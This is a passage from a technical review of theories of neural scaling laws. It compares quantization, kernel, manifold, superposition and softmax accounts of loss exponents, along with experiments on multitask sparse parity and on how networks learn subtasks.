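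The waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. With heights in suitable units, a barrier of height b takes a time t = t₀ · e^b to cross. Gokhale assumes that heights have an exponential distribution, with a probability e^(−μx) that a barrier is higher than x. The probability that a wait is longer than t is then

e^(−μ · ln(t/t₀)) = (t/t₀)^(−μ)

which is a power law. If μ is below 1, the longest waits dominate the total, and n crossings take a time proportional to n^(1/μ). Gokhale further assumes that the error after n crossings is proportional to 1/n. The error therefore falls as S^(−μ) with training steps S.

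More data speeds up the search between crossings and gives the same exponent μ, so α_D = α_S, as in the quantization model. The parameter exponent also depends on how the network explores the possible algorithms, so no equation relates it to the data exponent. The most useful improvements only need to come first on average.

Gokhale borrows the exponential distribution of barriers from the physics of glass and reports no experiments. To match the data exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, μ must be about 0.1, and doubling the number of crossings then takes about 1,000 times as many steps. With waits this uneven, the number of crossings in a given time would vary between training runs with a standard deviation about as large as its mean, whereas Kaplan and colleagues estimated that different random starts change the loss by only about 0.02 nats. The account would fit this estimate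 only if many such processes ran in parallel and their differences averaged out.

### Stored facts and limited capacity

The quantization model assumes that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, examined how facts share the capacity of a single matrix. They represent each input i by a vector e_i with w entries and each possible output y by a vector u_y. To store the fact that input i has output f(i), they add the outer product of e_i and u_f(i), multiplied by a weight q_i, to a w × w matrix M. To recall the fact, the model chooses the output y with the largest score e_iᵀ M u_y.

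Facts whose vectors are perpendicular do not interfere with each other. When there are more facts than dimensions, the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so each stored fact adds noise to the recall of others. Recall succeeds when the fact's own contribution outweighs this noise, so a gradual change in the weights can suddenly change the answer.

*A Tale of Tails* (2024) gives the resulting error for power-law frequencies as approximately

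E ≈ D^(−α/(α+1)) + w^(−c)

The first term is Hutter's result for a learner with unlimited memory, and the second comes from limited capacity. The exponent c in the second term depends on how the weights q_i vary between facts. So, unlike in the quantization model, frequencies alone do not determine how the error falls with size. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) notes that Cabannes and colleagues considered a fixed number of possible outputs, which is closer to sorting inputs into classes than to recalling a different answer for each question.

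Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, start from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. One way to describe a corpus is to give a model plus a record of whatever the model fails to predict. A small model shortens this description most by capturing grammar, which helps predict every sentence. Larger models also capture common facts, and then rarer ones.

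Their artificial language combines a fixed syntax with a growing stock of facts. Each sentence either repeats an earlier fact, with a probability that rises with past use, or introduces a new one. This process generates power-law frequencies without assuming them directly. Up to logarithmic factors, the reducible loss is at most

A · D^(−(1−h)) + B / D

where h, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly new facts appear. The first term comes from facts and the second from syntax. The frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k^(−1/h), so the exponent 1 − h equals α/(α+1) once again. Syntax lies outside the list of facts and has its own, faster rate of learning, which is the main departure from a single quanta sequence.

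Pan and colleagues also trained models of various sizes on synthetic facts about individuals whose frequencies in the data followed a power law. As models grew, the loss fell first on the most common facts and later on rarer ones. Each model had a frequency below which it failed to recall facts, even after sufficient training. These results support the predicted order and a capacity limit, but only for simple facts in data built to have the required frequencies.

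### Three limits in one framework: Effective Frontiers

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) generalises the quantization model by separating the list of units from the resources needed to learn them. It writes the reducible loss as Σ p_k · q_k, where q_k is the share of error remaining on pattern k. A frontier at rank n separates patterns the network has mostly learned from those it mostly hasn't, and the loss is proportional to n^(−α). Parameters, data and training steps each limit how far the frontier can advance.

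- **Capacity.** The frontier is proportional to N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and measures how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. This gives α_N = γα. The quantization model corresponds to γ = 1.
- **Coverage.** A network cannot learn a pattern that is missing from its data. This gives α_D = α/(α+1), as in the quantization model.
- **Optimisation.** Each occurrence of a pattern removes a fraction of the remaining error on it, and this fraction is smaller for rarer patterns. After S steps the remaining error is about e^(−c·S·p_k^β), with c a constant, which gives α_S = α/(β(α+1)).

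In an analysis of deep linear networks, a simplified type whose layers only multiply and add, β is 2 or more. The network then learns rare patterns more slowly, both because they occur less often and because it learns less from each occurrence. The exponent for training steps is at most half the exponent for data, whereas the quantization model makes them equal. For α = 0.5 and β = 2, halving the loss takes 64 times as many steps, compared with 8 times as many under the quantization model.

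In experiments with an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, Zou and colleagues measured β at about 2.03 and γ at about 0.53. With α = 0.5, this γ gives a parameter exponent of 0.27, which is lower than the data exponent of 0.33, whereas the quantization model requires the parameter exponent to be the higher of the two.

Zou and colleagues also propose that the tightest of the three limits determines the loss, and that this reconciles Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing a computing budget with the Chinchilla study's advice. If training steps are the limit, which is meant to be Kaplan and colleagues' case, the best network size grows as the budget raised to the power α_S/(α_N + α_S). If data is the limit, α_D replaces α_S. Because α_S is smaller than α_D in this framework, network size should grow more slowly in the first case. But Kaplan and colleagues recommended faster growth than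 the Chinchilla study did, so the formulas predict the opposite of the actual difference unless the two cases differ in some other way.

### Where the accounts agree and disagree

The following table compares the predicted exponents. A dash means that the account gives no prediction.

| Account | Parameters (α_N) | Data (α_D) | Training steps (α_S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | α | α/(α+1) | α/(α+1) |
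| Brill, discrete regime | 1, for degrees of freedom | 1/2 | – |
| Song and colleagues | 1/3 | – | – |
| Gokhale | not tied to α_D | μ | μ |
| Cabannes and colleagues | depends on storage weights | α/(α+1) | – |
| Pan and colleagues | – | α/(α+1) | – |
| Zou and colleagues | γα | α/(α+1) | α/(β(α+1)) |

Most of these accounts, including Brill's (where α = 1), predict the data exponent α/(α+1). This exponent follows from power-law frequencies and the need to see a unit before learning it, so measuring α_D alone can't distinguish them.

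These accounts differ on whether units are all-or-nothing. Brill lets each unit improve gradually, as do Song and colleagues, and Arora and Goyal treat competence as a fraction. The choice often doesn't affect the scaling exponent. Zou and colleagues show that the shape of a pattern's learning curve changes only the constant in front of the power law, provided that all patterns follow the same curve at different speeds. Testing for sudden learning therefore requires loss curves for single subtasks or tokens.

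Independence between units is a strong assumption. Zou and colleagues require the gradients of different patterns to be almost perpendicular, so that training on one barely affects another. Brill likewise treats the total loss as a sum of separate losses, one for each unit, as do Song and colleagues. Other accounts include some dependence. In Arora and Goyal's theory, texts require several skills at once. Each of Gokhale's crossings starts from the algorithm reached by the previous one, and facts in an associative memory interfere with one another.

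The accounts also make opposite predictions about how a unit's size changes with its rank. A γ of 0.53 is equivalent to quanta that grow with rank, so that the 400th takes up about 3.4 times as many parameters as the 100th. In the resource model, a rarer subtask receives fewer neurons, because extra neurons help more on common ones. With α = 0.5, the 400th subtask would receive about a third as many neurons as the 100th.

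## Accounts that need no discrete units

In one regime of Brill's percolation model, a larger network only approximates a single function more finely. Several theories apply this picture to learning in general. They explain a smooth loss curve without hidden steps, and a sudden jump in a test score may reflect only how the test is scored. Some of these theories also predict the scaling exponent from properties that researchers can measure separately, whereas it is hard to observe how often each quantum is used.

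### Dividing a manifold more finely

An image with a million pixels has a million coordinates, but images of one rigid object turning in space differ in only three independent ways. They therefore lie on a three-dimensional surface, called a data manifold, within the space of all possible images. The manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent ways examples can vary.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argued that a network uses extra parameters to divide the data manifold into smaller regions. Suppose the manifold is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the network cuts it into N small cubes with sides of length s. Then N = s^(−d). If the network gives each small cube one constant value, its error is roughly proportional to s. A sloping piece also captures the slope of the true function, which leaves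 an error proportional to s². Many networks compute functions that consist of such sloping pieces. Their mean squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴, and so is their reducible cross-entropy, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows as the square of small errors. Since s = N^(−1/d),

L − L∞ ∝ N^(−4/d)

For d = 20, the exponent is 0.2. Halving s takes 2^20 (about a million) times as many parameters and divides the reducible loss by 16. Halving the reducible loss takes 32 times as many parameters.

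Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by generating labels with random networks that had 2 to 19 inputs and training other networks to reproduce them. They estimated d separately, from the distances between each example's internal activations and those of its nearest neighbours. The value of 4/α was close to this estimate. When the function to learn was a sum of separate functions of three inputs each, the measured dimension was roughly the total for all the functions, but the exponent was that of a single three-input function. When a task splits into parts, a network can thus exploit the split, and the part with the highest dimension sets the exponent.

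The theory fits language less well. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The measurement is still consistent with the theory, in which 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, but this is a weak test because any dimension above 53 would have been consistent too. The implied dimension also depends on the fitted exponent and the formula. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 gives about 12, while *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which uses 2/d instead of 4/d, derives about 5.7 from the Chinchilla results.

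Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. If D training examples are scattered over the manifold, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example is proportional to D^(−1/d). This distance plays the same role as s, so the data exponent is also about 4/d, whereas in the quantization model the data exponent must be smaller than the parameter exponent. Networks trained on synthetic data followed the 4/d rule, but the relation was less clear for standard image datasets.

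Two of their image experiments suggest that the exponent depends on the inputs more than on the answers. Merging the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images of a similar dataset changed it considerably. The first result is also compatible with quanta, because although broader classes make some distinctions unnecessary, removing a regular share of the quanta from the sequence would not change the exponent.

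### Error as a sum over modes

Kernel regression predicts a new input's output from the outputs of training inputs, relying more on similar ones. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. Training an extremely wide network from a suitable random start is equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so results about kernel regression apply to such networks.

A kernel has a list of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions or modes, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the kernel biases learning towards it. For inputs on a circle, the modes can be sine and cosine waves, and a smooth kernel has larger eigenvalues for low-frequency waves than for high-frequency ones. Any function learnable with the kernel is a weighted sum of its modes.

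Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, showed that the expected error is a sum with one term per mode, and derived an approximate formula for each term. Apart from a factor common to all modes, the share of mode k's initial error that remains is

1 / (1 + λ_k/κ)²

where λ_k is the mode's eigenvalue and κ is a threshold that falls as the training set grows. A mode with an eigenvalue ten times the threshold keeps less than 1 per cent of its error, and one with a tenth of the threshold keeps 83 per cent. The learner therefore picks up modes roughly in order of eigenvalue.

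Bahri and colleagues considered eigenvalues that follow a power law, λ_k = k^(−(1+α_K)). With D examples, the learner has mostly captured the modes up to a rank proportional to D. If each mode contributes to the target in proportion to its eigenvalue, the remaining error is roughly

Σ_(k>D) k^(−(1+α_K)) ∝ D^(−α_K)

The same exponent applies to parameters. The account also connects to the manifold theory, because the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional manifold must fall at least as fast as a power law whose exponent depends on d. If they fall no faster than this, α_K is inversely proportional to d.

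This sum has the same form as the one in the quantization model, with modes in place of quanta. Both accounts need a long list of modes or quanta. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* attributes the scaling law to a spectrum with no natural cutoff, so modelling more modes always helps a little. Both accounts also usually take their power law from the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) traces the non-trivial exponents of linear models to power laws in the inputs and in the function to be learned.

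The kernel account differs from the basic quantization model mainly in how much the learner gets from one example. In the quantization model, an example helps with only one quantum, and the learner reaches a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). In the kernel account, each mode extends over all inputs, so every example carries information about every mode and the learner reaches a rank proportional to D. The data and parameter exponents are therefore equal.

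Modes also improve gradually. With α_K = 0.5, the remaining share of a mode's error falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the dataset grows about twelvefold. For a quantum with a threshold of τ = 100 examples, the chance that the network still lacks it falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the dataset grows 1.3-fold. But for Hutter's learner, with τ = 1, the dataset must grow 22-fold for the same fall, even though the learner acquires each feature instantly in any one run. Averaging over runs can therefore make sudden learning look more gradual than kernel learning.

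Learning curves can also have steps without discrete units, so steps alone do not show that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces. Bordelon and colleagues found that when inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the learner acquires modes in groups, in successive stages. In 100 dimensions, it needs on the order of 100 examples to learn the linear part of a function and 10,000 to learn the quadratic part.

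The weakest part of the kernel account is its assumption that the kernel stays fixed. A real language model learns new internal features during training, which changes how it measures similarity. The modes and their order can therefore change too.

### Longer usable context

The manifold and kernel theories use nothing specific to language. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues instead derive the data exponent from two measurable properties of text.

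The entropy exponent γ describes how much extra context helps. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it. It falls towards a floor, H∞, as the context grows:

H_n − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The correlation exponent β describes how the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often the two occur n positions apart with how often this would happen by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting table measures its strongest pattern and falls roughly as n^(−β).

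A corpus of D tokens gives only estimates of these links, with random errors proportional to D^(−1/2). A link at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2). The longest usable distance, n*, is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2β)). If the network makes good use of the context up to n* and none beyond it, its loss is close to the entropy at that distance:

L − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

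The predicted data exponent is thus α_D = γ/(2β). The researchers measured γ and β for TinyStories (short stories written by language models) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles).

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted α_D | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times as much |
| WikiText-103 | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 136 times as much |

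They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each corpus. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted ranges for all eight points on the WikiText curve and for up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve. In a more demanding test, they took the loss curve for each context length n and rescaled the amount of data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^γ. The rescaled curves fell approximately onto a single curve, as the theory predicts.

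The prediction has no parameters fitted to the learning curves, which is a strong point in its favour. The researchers did estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, because no corpus is large enough to count long contexts directly, but several architectures gave similar values. The experiments cover only usable distances of up to a few tens of tokens, far short of the contexts that current language models can handle.

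In this theory, the network needs a threshold amount of data to use context from each distance back, much as it needs τ examples to learn each quantum. But the formula does not include a list of skills or how often each is used. Learning to use distant context could still involve many separate skills, so the derivation does not rule out quanta. It shows that the exponent can be predicted without identifying them.

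### Overlapping features

A language model's width is the number of entries in the vector it uses to represent each token. A model may have a width of a few thousand but a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and it must also represent concepts that no single token expresses. It can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

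*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies how superposition affects scaling in a small network. The network is trained to compress a long list of features into a vector of width w and then recover the list. In the notation used for quanta, feature k appears with probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

Under weak superposition, a network of width w represents roughly the w most frequent features, each in its own perpendicular direction, and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, and therefore to w^(−α). This closely matches the quantization model, with width in place of the number of quanta.

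Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. If F directions of length 1 share a space of w dimensions, the squared overlap of the worst pair is at least

(F − w) / (w · (F − 1))

which is about 1/w when F is much larger than w. For 50,000 features, this limit is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. Doubling the width thus halves the interference, and with it the loss, whatever the frequencies of the features.

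Liu and colleagues moved the network between these regimes without changing the data, by adjusting a training setting that shrinks or enlarges its weights. They tried frequencies that fell with rank exponentially, as a power law, and linearly. Only power-law frequencies produced a power-law loss under weak superposition, while all three did under strong superposition, with exponents close to 1. When frequencies fell very steeply, however, the exponent under strong superposition rose above 1, to about 2α.

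They also found strong superposition in four families of openly released language models, whose losses were roughly consistent with a width exponent of 1. If this mechanism dominates, no frontier divides the features a network has from those it lacks, and widening the network improves its representation of all of them at once. Pan and colleagues' experiments on factual recall suggest such a frontier, since each of their models failed on facts below a certain frequency. The two findings may concern different limits, because the superposition network has no transformer layers and so tests how well a network can represent features, not whether it has learned a fact or a procedure.

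### Exponents that the architecture fixes

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that the exponents of current language models are the same for a wide range of data. Their formula has separate terms for training time S, width w and depth ℓ:

L = L∞ + c_S/S^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here S is the number of training steps, weighted by their size. The width term comes from superposition. The depth term assumes that many layers do similar work, so their errors partly average out. The data mainly determine the coefficients c_S, c_w and c_ℓ. A transformer has about 12w²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the loss falls as N^(−1/3). Song and colleagues got their exponent by the same step. When training uses each example only once, D grows roughly in proportion to S, and the data exponent is also 1/3.

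*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) traces the exponent for training time to the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Language models use softmax to predict the next token, and their attention heads use it to weight earlier tokens. Softmax makes one option almost certain only when that option's score is far above the others.

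Suppose the network already ranks the options correctly and only has to increase the overall scale of its scores, b. Most examples soon have a clear winner, but those with a near-tie between the top two options remain uncertain. If near-ties of every size occur in the data, the share of examples that are still uncertain is proportional to 1/b, and so is the loss. Training increases b at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss:

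db/dS ∝ 1/b²

Therefore b³ is proportional to S, so b grows as S^(1/3) and the loss falls as S^(−1/3). Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. The power law arises because the slope approaches zero as the scores grow, and it does not require power-law frequencies.

In a small network with one softmax in the middle and another at the output, the loss followed this law whenever at least one softmax had to produce nearly certain choices. When neither had to, the loss could fall much faster. In Pythia models, the scores of some attention heads grew approximately as S^(1/3) late in training, but those of the output softmax did not. To test whether the output softmax was responsible, the researchers trained a Pythia model to copy another model's scores directly, which bypassed that softmax. Some attention scores kept growing, and the late part of the loss curve still had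 an exponent near 1/3, which makes attention the more likely bottleneck.

The value 1/3 is weaker evidence than these internal measurements. Fits to four Pythia models with a free exponent gave values between 0.31 and 0.37, but each fit also included an adjustable floor, and changes in the floor can offset changes in the exponent. The quantization model also gives 1/3 for training steps if α = 0.5. The softmax theory also leaves out the randomness of training on batches, and Liu and Gore describe universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

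The universal exponents conflict with the lower values that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that the language-statistics analysis ignores the irreducible loss, which would make its exponents too small. Liu and Gore suggest that both results could hold at different stages of training. Early on, predictions are spread over many tokens, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the data can determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become sharper and the exponent becomes 1/3. The predicted exponents for TinyStories and WikiText differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, so the difference between the two corpora does not resolve the conflict.

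Even if the universal account is right, use frequencies could still affect the coefficients, the exponent early in training and the order in which a network learns its skills. An experiment that varied the frequencies could distinguish the accounts. If α rose from 0.5 to 1, the quantization model's exponent for training steps would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The softmax account would predict 1/3 in both cases, provided that training ran long enough and the data still contained near-ties.

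## Do networks learn known subtasks one at a time?

To test whether a network learns each subtask suddenly, researchers need a separate loss curve for each one, but no one has a list of the subtasks in natural text. Researchers therefore build artificial datasets from subtasks they choose. Several studies have used the dataset that Michaud and colleagues designed to test the quantization model.

### Multitask sparse parity

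The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of the bits at a few fixed positions in a long string, and the network has to learn which positions. Michaud and colleagues combined many of these problems into multitask sparse parity. Each input starts with one control bit per subtask, and exactly one control bit is 1. The remaining bits are random task bits, and the active control bit determines which of them the network must take the parity of.

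Suppose that there are four subtasks and that the eight task bits are 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0. The answer then depends on the control bits:

| Control bits | Positions that count | Bits at those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 | 1, 2 and 5 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 | 2, 4 and 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

A network that uses only two of the three relevant bits in a parity subtask can still only guess, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Its loss on the subtask is 1 bit until it uses all three, and can then fall to zero. Discreteness is therefore built into the dataset, as are monogenic examples and power-law frequencies. Experiments on it can show whether these properties produce a scaling law in a real network, but not whether language has them.

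The main experiment had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, with α = 0.4. Each subtask depended on three of the bits, which can be chosen in 161,700 ways. The most common subtask made up about 35 per cent of examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. To study scaling with parameters and training steps, they used a new batch of 20,000 examples at each of 200,000 steps. To study scaling with data, they trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded the lowest test loss. The smallest set contained about 3,450 examples of the most common subtask but, on average, less than one of the rarest.

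The average loss fell approximately as a power law in parameters, data and steps, while the loss on individual subtasks stayed on a plateau and then dropped. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask had an approximate minimum network size and amount of data needed to learn it. The order was less regular when network size varied, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a small network learns. The experiments that varied the amount of data all used the same random seed, so they did not test the effect of the starting weights.

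### Why the loss fell faster than predicted

The experiment matched the predicted mechanism better than the predicted exponents. The quantization model assumes that the time to learn a subtask is proportional to 1/p_k, but the measured time was closer to p_k^(−0.81), so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. The exponent for training steps was about 0.45, while the predicted value was 0.4/1.4, or 0.29.

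Michaud and colleagues attribute the steeper curve to rare subtasks being learned faster, but this explains only part of the gap. If learning times are proportional to p_k^(−0.81), the n-th subtask takes a time proportional to n^(0.81 · 1.4), or n^1.13. The number of subtasks learned in S steps is then proportional to S^0.88, and the loss, which is proportional to n^(−0.4), falls as S^(−0.35). The exponent rises from 0.29 to 0.35, which still leaves a gap of 0.10.

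The prediction also assumes an endless list of subtasks, but this list had only 500. A network that has learned the 10 most common subtasks still lacks those needed for about 27 per cent of examples, and one that has learned the 100 most common lacks those needed for 6.5 per cent. With an endless list, the shares would be 31 and 13 per cent. The loss therefore falls faster with the finite list, and once the network has learned about 90 subtasks, the local exponent is twice the value for an endless list.

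The following table gives the resulting exponents for training steps if subtasks are learned in order of frequency.

| Range over which the exponent is fitted | Learning time ∝ 1/p_k | Learning time ∝ p_k^(−0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| Endless list | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| From 1 to 100 of 500 subtasks | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| From 10 to 100 of 500 subtasks | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The finite length of the list can therefore account for the rest of the gap. How much it contributes depends on the range of the fit, so the two effects cannot be separated using the measured 0.45. The measured learning times are better evidence against the 1/p_k assumption, because they do not depend on the length of the list in this way.

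A finite list of subtasks may also help explain the data exponents, which were well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suggest that early stopping was the cause, because the average test loss reached its minimum before the networks had learned every subtask they could. The number of subtasks learned, including those learned after that point, was roughly proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted. But with a finite list, the loss would fall more steeply than predicted even if this number were exactly right, especially when α is small.

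A finite list of subtasks can only raise the parameter exponent, so it could explain why the exponent was above α when α was large, but not why it was below α when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suggest that network size affects the training process as well as capacity.

### A model with exact learning curves

The quantization model assumes that each subtask has a learning time, but does not derive it from the training process. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied a derivation for a simplified learner. Their learner starts with the solution to every subtask built in, as a function g_k that gives the correct parity on subtask k and zero elsewhere. It only has to learn how strongly to use each solution. Its output is

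f = Σ a_k · b_k · g_k

where a_k and b_k are adjustable parameters. Let r_k = a_k · b_k be the strength of subtask k, scaled so that 1 means fully learned. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

dr_k/dt = 2η · p_k · r_k · (1 − r_k)

where η is the learning rate. If r_k starts near zero, it grows very slowly at first. A larger a_k speeds up the growth of b_k and vice versa, so progress accelerates until r_k nears 1. The result is an S-shaped curve. With one parameter per subtask instead of a product of two, progress would be fastest at the start and there would be no plateau.

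The frequency p_k changes only how fast a subtask is learned, so every subtask follows the same curve, stretched in time by 1/p_k. The model therefore has the same exponents as the quantization model. Nam and colleagues also derive an exponent for compute, defined as the number of parameters times the number of training steps. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when the network trains just long enough to learn the rarest subtask it has room for, which gives an exponent of α/(α+2). For α = 0.4 this is 1/6, so halving the loss takes 64 times the compute.

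In their equations, the loss falls clearly faster with 50,000 subtasks and α = 0.1 than the formula for an endless list predicts, because about a third of the examples in an endless list would belong to subtasks beyond the 50,000th.

In this model, the learner starts the subtasks in order but learns many of the later ones at the same time. If α = 0.6 and every subtask's strength starts at one millionth, each strength takes about 54 per cent as long to grow from 5 to 95 per cent as it took to reach 5 per cent. Each of the three most common subtasks then reaches 95 per cent before the next one reaches 5 per cent, but the fourth does not. About 30 more subtasks pass 5 per cent while the hundredth is rising from 5 to 95 per cent. The scaling law still holds despite this overlap because it requires only that the curves have the same shape.

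Nam and colleagues compared the model with a real network of 1,000 hidden neurons on five subtasks with 32 task bits. The network does not start with the solutions, so they adjusted the model to match a network trained on a single subtask. The adjusted model learned 22 times more slowly and needed 800 examples and four neurons per subtask. It then predicted fairly well when the five subtasks would emerge as training time, data or width increased.

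The real network took longer than the model to complete a subtask during training, because several neurons each learned part of the solution at a different speed. But as data increased, the network improved more abruptly than the model. With half the required examples, the model reaches a strength of 29 per cent, whereas the network learned little. Narrow networks also sometimes used their neurons for a rare subtask instead of a more common one.

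In a transformer with α = 0.9, the time a subtask took to reach 5 per cent was proportional to 1/p_k. This supports the original assumption about learning times, but the test covered only five subtasks.

### Sudden learning without built-in solutions

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, removed the built-in solutions and proved that sudden learning can still occur. In their task, the input x is a list of d random numbers, and the correct output is

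f(x) = Σ a_k · σ(v_k · x)

Here each v_k is a hidden direction, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the weights a_k fall as k^(−β). A network with one hidden layer has to discover the directions from examples. Each direction is a subtask, but every example involves all of them, so the examples are polygenic. The subtasks differ in how much they contribute rather than in how often they occur.

At the start, each neuron points in a random direction and barely overlaps with any v_k. Let q be the square of the overlap between a neuron and the direction it will eventually learn, so that q = 1 means a perfect match. For one choice of σ, and while q is small, it grows approximately as

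dq/dt = 8 · a_k · q²

The solution is q(t) = 1 / (1/q₀ − 8 · a_k · t), where q₀ is the starting value. q rises steeply as t nears 1/(8 · a_k · q₀). If q₀ is 0.001, q is only 0.01 after 90 per cent of this time and 0.1 after 99 per cent. The loss stays almost constant and then drops by an amount proportional to a_k².

Ren and colleagues proved that this also holds when a network learns many directions together. As d grows, the length of each transition shrinks towards zero relative to the waiting time. Once a neuron has learned a direction, that direction no longer contributes to the error, so the other neurons move towards the directions that remain. The order in which the network learns the directions depends on the weights and, to a lesser extent, on the random starting directions.

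Setting the loss reduction k^(−2β) equal to the quantization model's k^(−(α+1)) gives β = (α+1)/2. The exponent for the number of neurons is then 2β − 1 = α, as in the quantization model if width takes the place of parameters. But the exponent for training steps is (2β − 1)/β = 2α/(α+1), twice the quantization model's α/(α+1). They differ because the loss reduction is proportional to a_k², while the learning time is proportional to 1/a_k. A subtask with a hundredth of the loss reduction therefore takes only 10 times as long to learn.

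This result applies to a fixed learning rate. Learning weaker directions requires a smaller rate, because random variation between examples would otherwise drown out their signal. If each run uses the largest rate that still lets it learn its last direction, the learning time becomes proportional to 1/a_k², and the exponent returns to α/(α+1). The exponent therefore depends on both the distribution of subtasks and the training procedure.

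In a simulation with 1,024 directions and β = 0.8, many step-like curves added up to a smooth power law. The slope was slightly steeper than predicted, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the finite number of terms in the sum. The proof only covers perpendicular directions, normally distributed inputs and a function σ that makes each direction hard to find, so the long plateau results partly from the chosen task.

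### Competition between subtasks

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how sequentially a network learns. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to a task's frequency, the rarer task would have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. They call this pattern the Domino effect and explain it with three models of increasing simplicity.

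The Geometry model represents a network as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Each subtask has a direction in this space, and the network's skill at a subtask is the distance the network has moved in that direction. The subtasks' directions are perpendicular if there are enough parameters. The loss is the average error over the subtasks, weighted by how often each one occurs.

With ordinary gradient descent, the subtasks do not affect each other, and the learning time of the rarer one is roughly proportional to 1/p_k. The optimiser SignGD uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. The common subtask has a much larger gradient, so it determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. The rarer subtask then determines them, and however rare it is, the network learns it in at most about twice the time it needs for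 the common one. Adam, which was used in both the two-task experiment and the experiment with 500 subtasks, behaves in a way that is between gradient descent and SignGD. This is a plausible reason for the measured power of 0.81, although Michaud and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with another optimiser.

The Resource model leaves out the parameters and treats the network's ability to learn as a limited supply that subtasks share. Let u_k be the part of subtask k that the network has not yet learned, which starts at 1. It falls according to

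du_k/dt = −η · p_k · u_k / (W + Σ p_j · u_j)

The sum is over all subtasks, and W is the supply wasted, for example because of gradient noise. Liu and colleagues could reproduce the Geometry model's learning curves by adjusting only W.

The equation has two simple limits. If W is very large, each subtask is learned independently at a rate proportional to p_k, and the exponent for training steps is α/(α+1). If W is zero, we can add the equations for all subtasks to find that total learning proceeds at the constant rate η, so learning n subtasks takes time proportional to n and the exponent is α. These formulas use p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)); Liu and colleagues write the frequencies as k^(−α), so their α is larger by 1.

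For α = 0.4, the Resource model therefore allows exponents from 0.29 to 0.40 and learning times from p_k^(−1) to p_k^(−0.71). The measured power of 0.81 lies within the range for learning times. As training removes the errors on common subtasks, the sum in the denominator shrinks and W matters more, so the exponent should drift towards 0.29 late in training.

The Domino model is the simplest of the three. It assumes that subtasks differ so much that the network starts learning each one only after it finishes the one before. If each takes the same time, the exponent for training steps is again α. In simulations of the Geometry model with SignGD, however, the network learned subtasks strictly one at a time only for steep frequency distributions and the first few subtasks. The other learning curves were smoother and overlapped.

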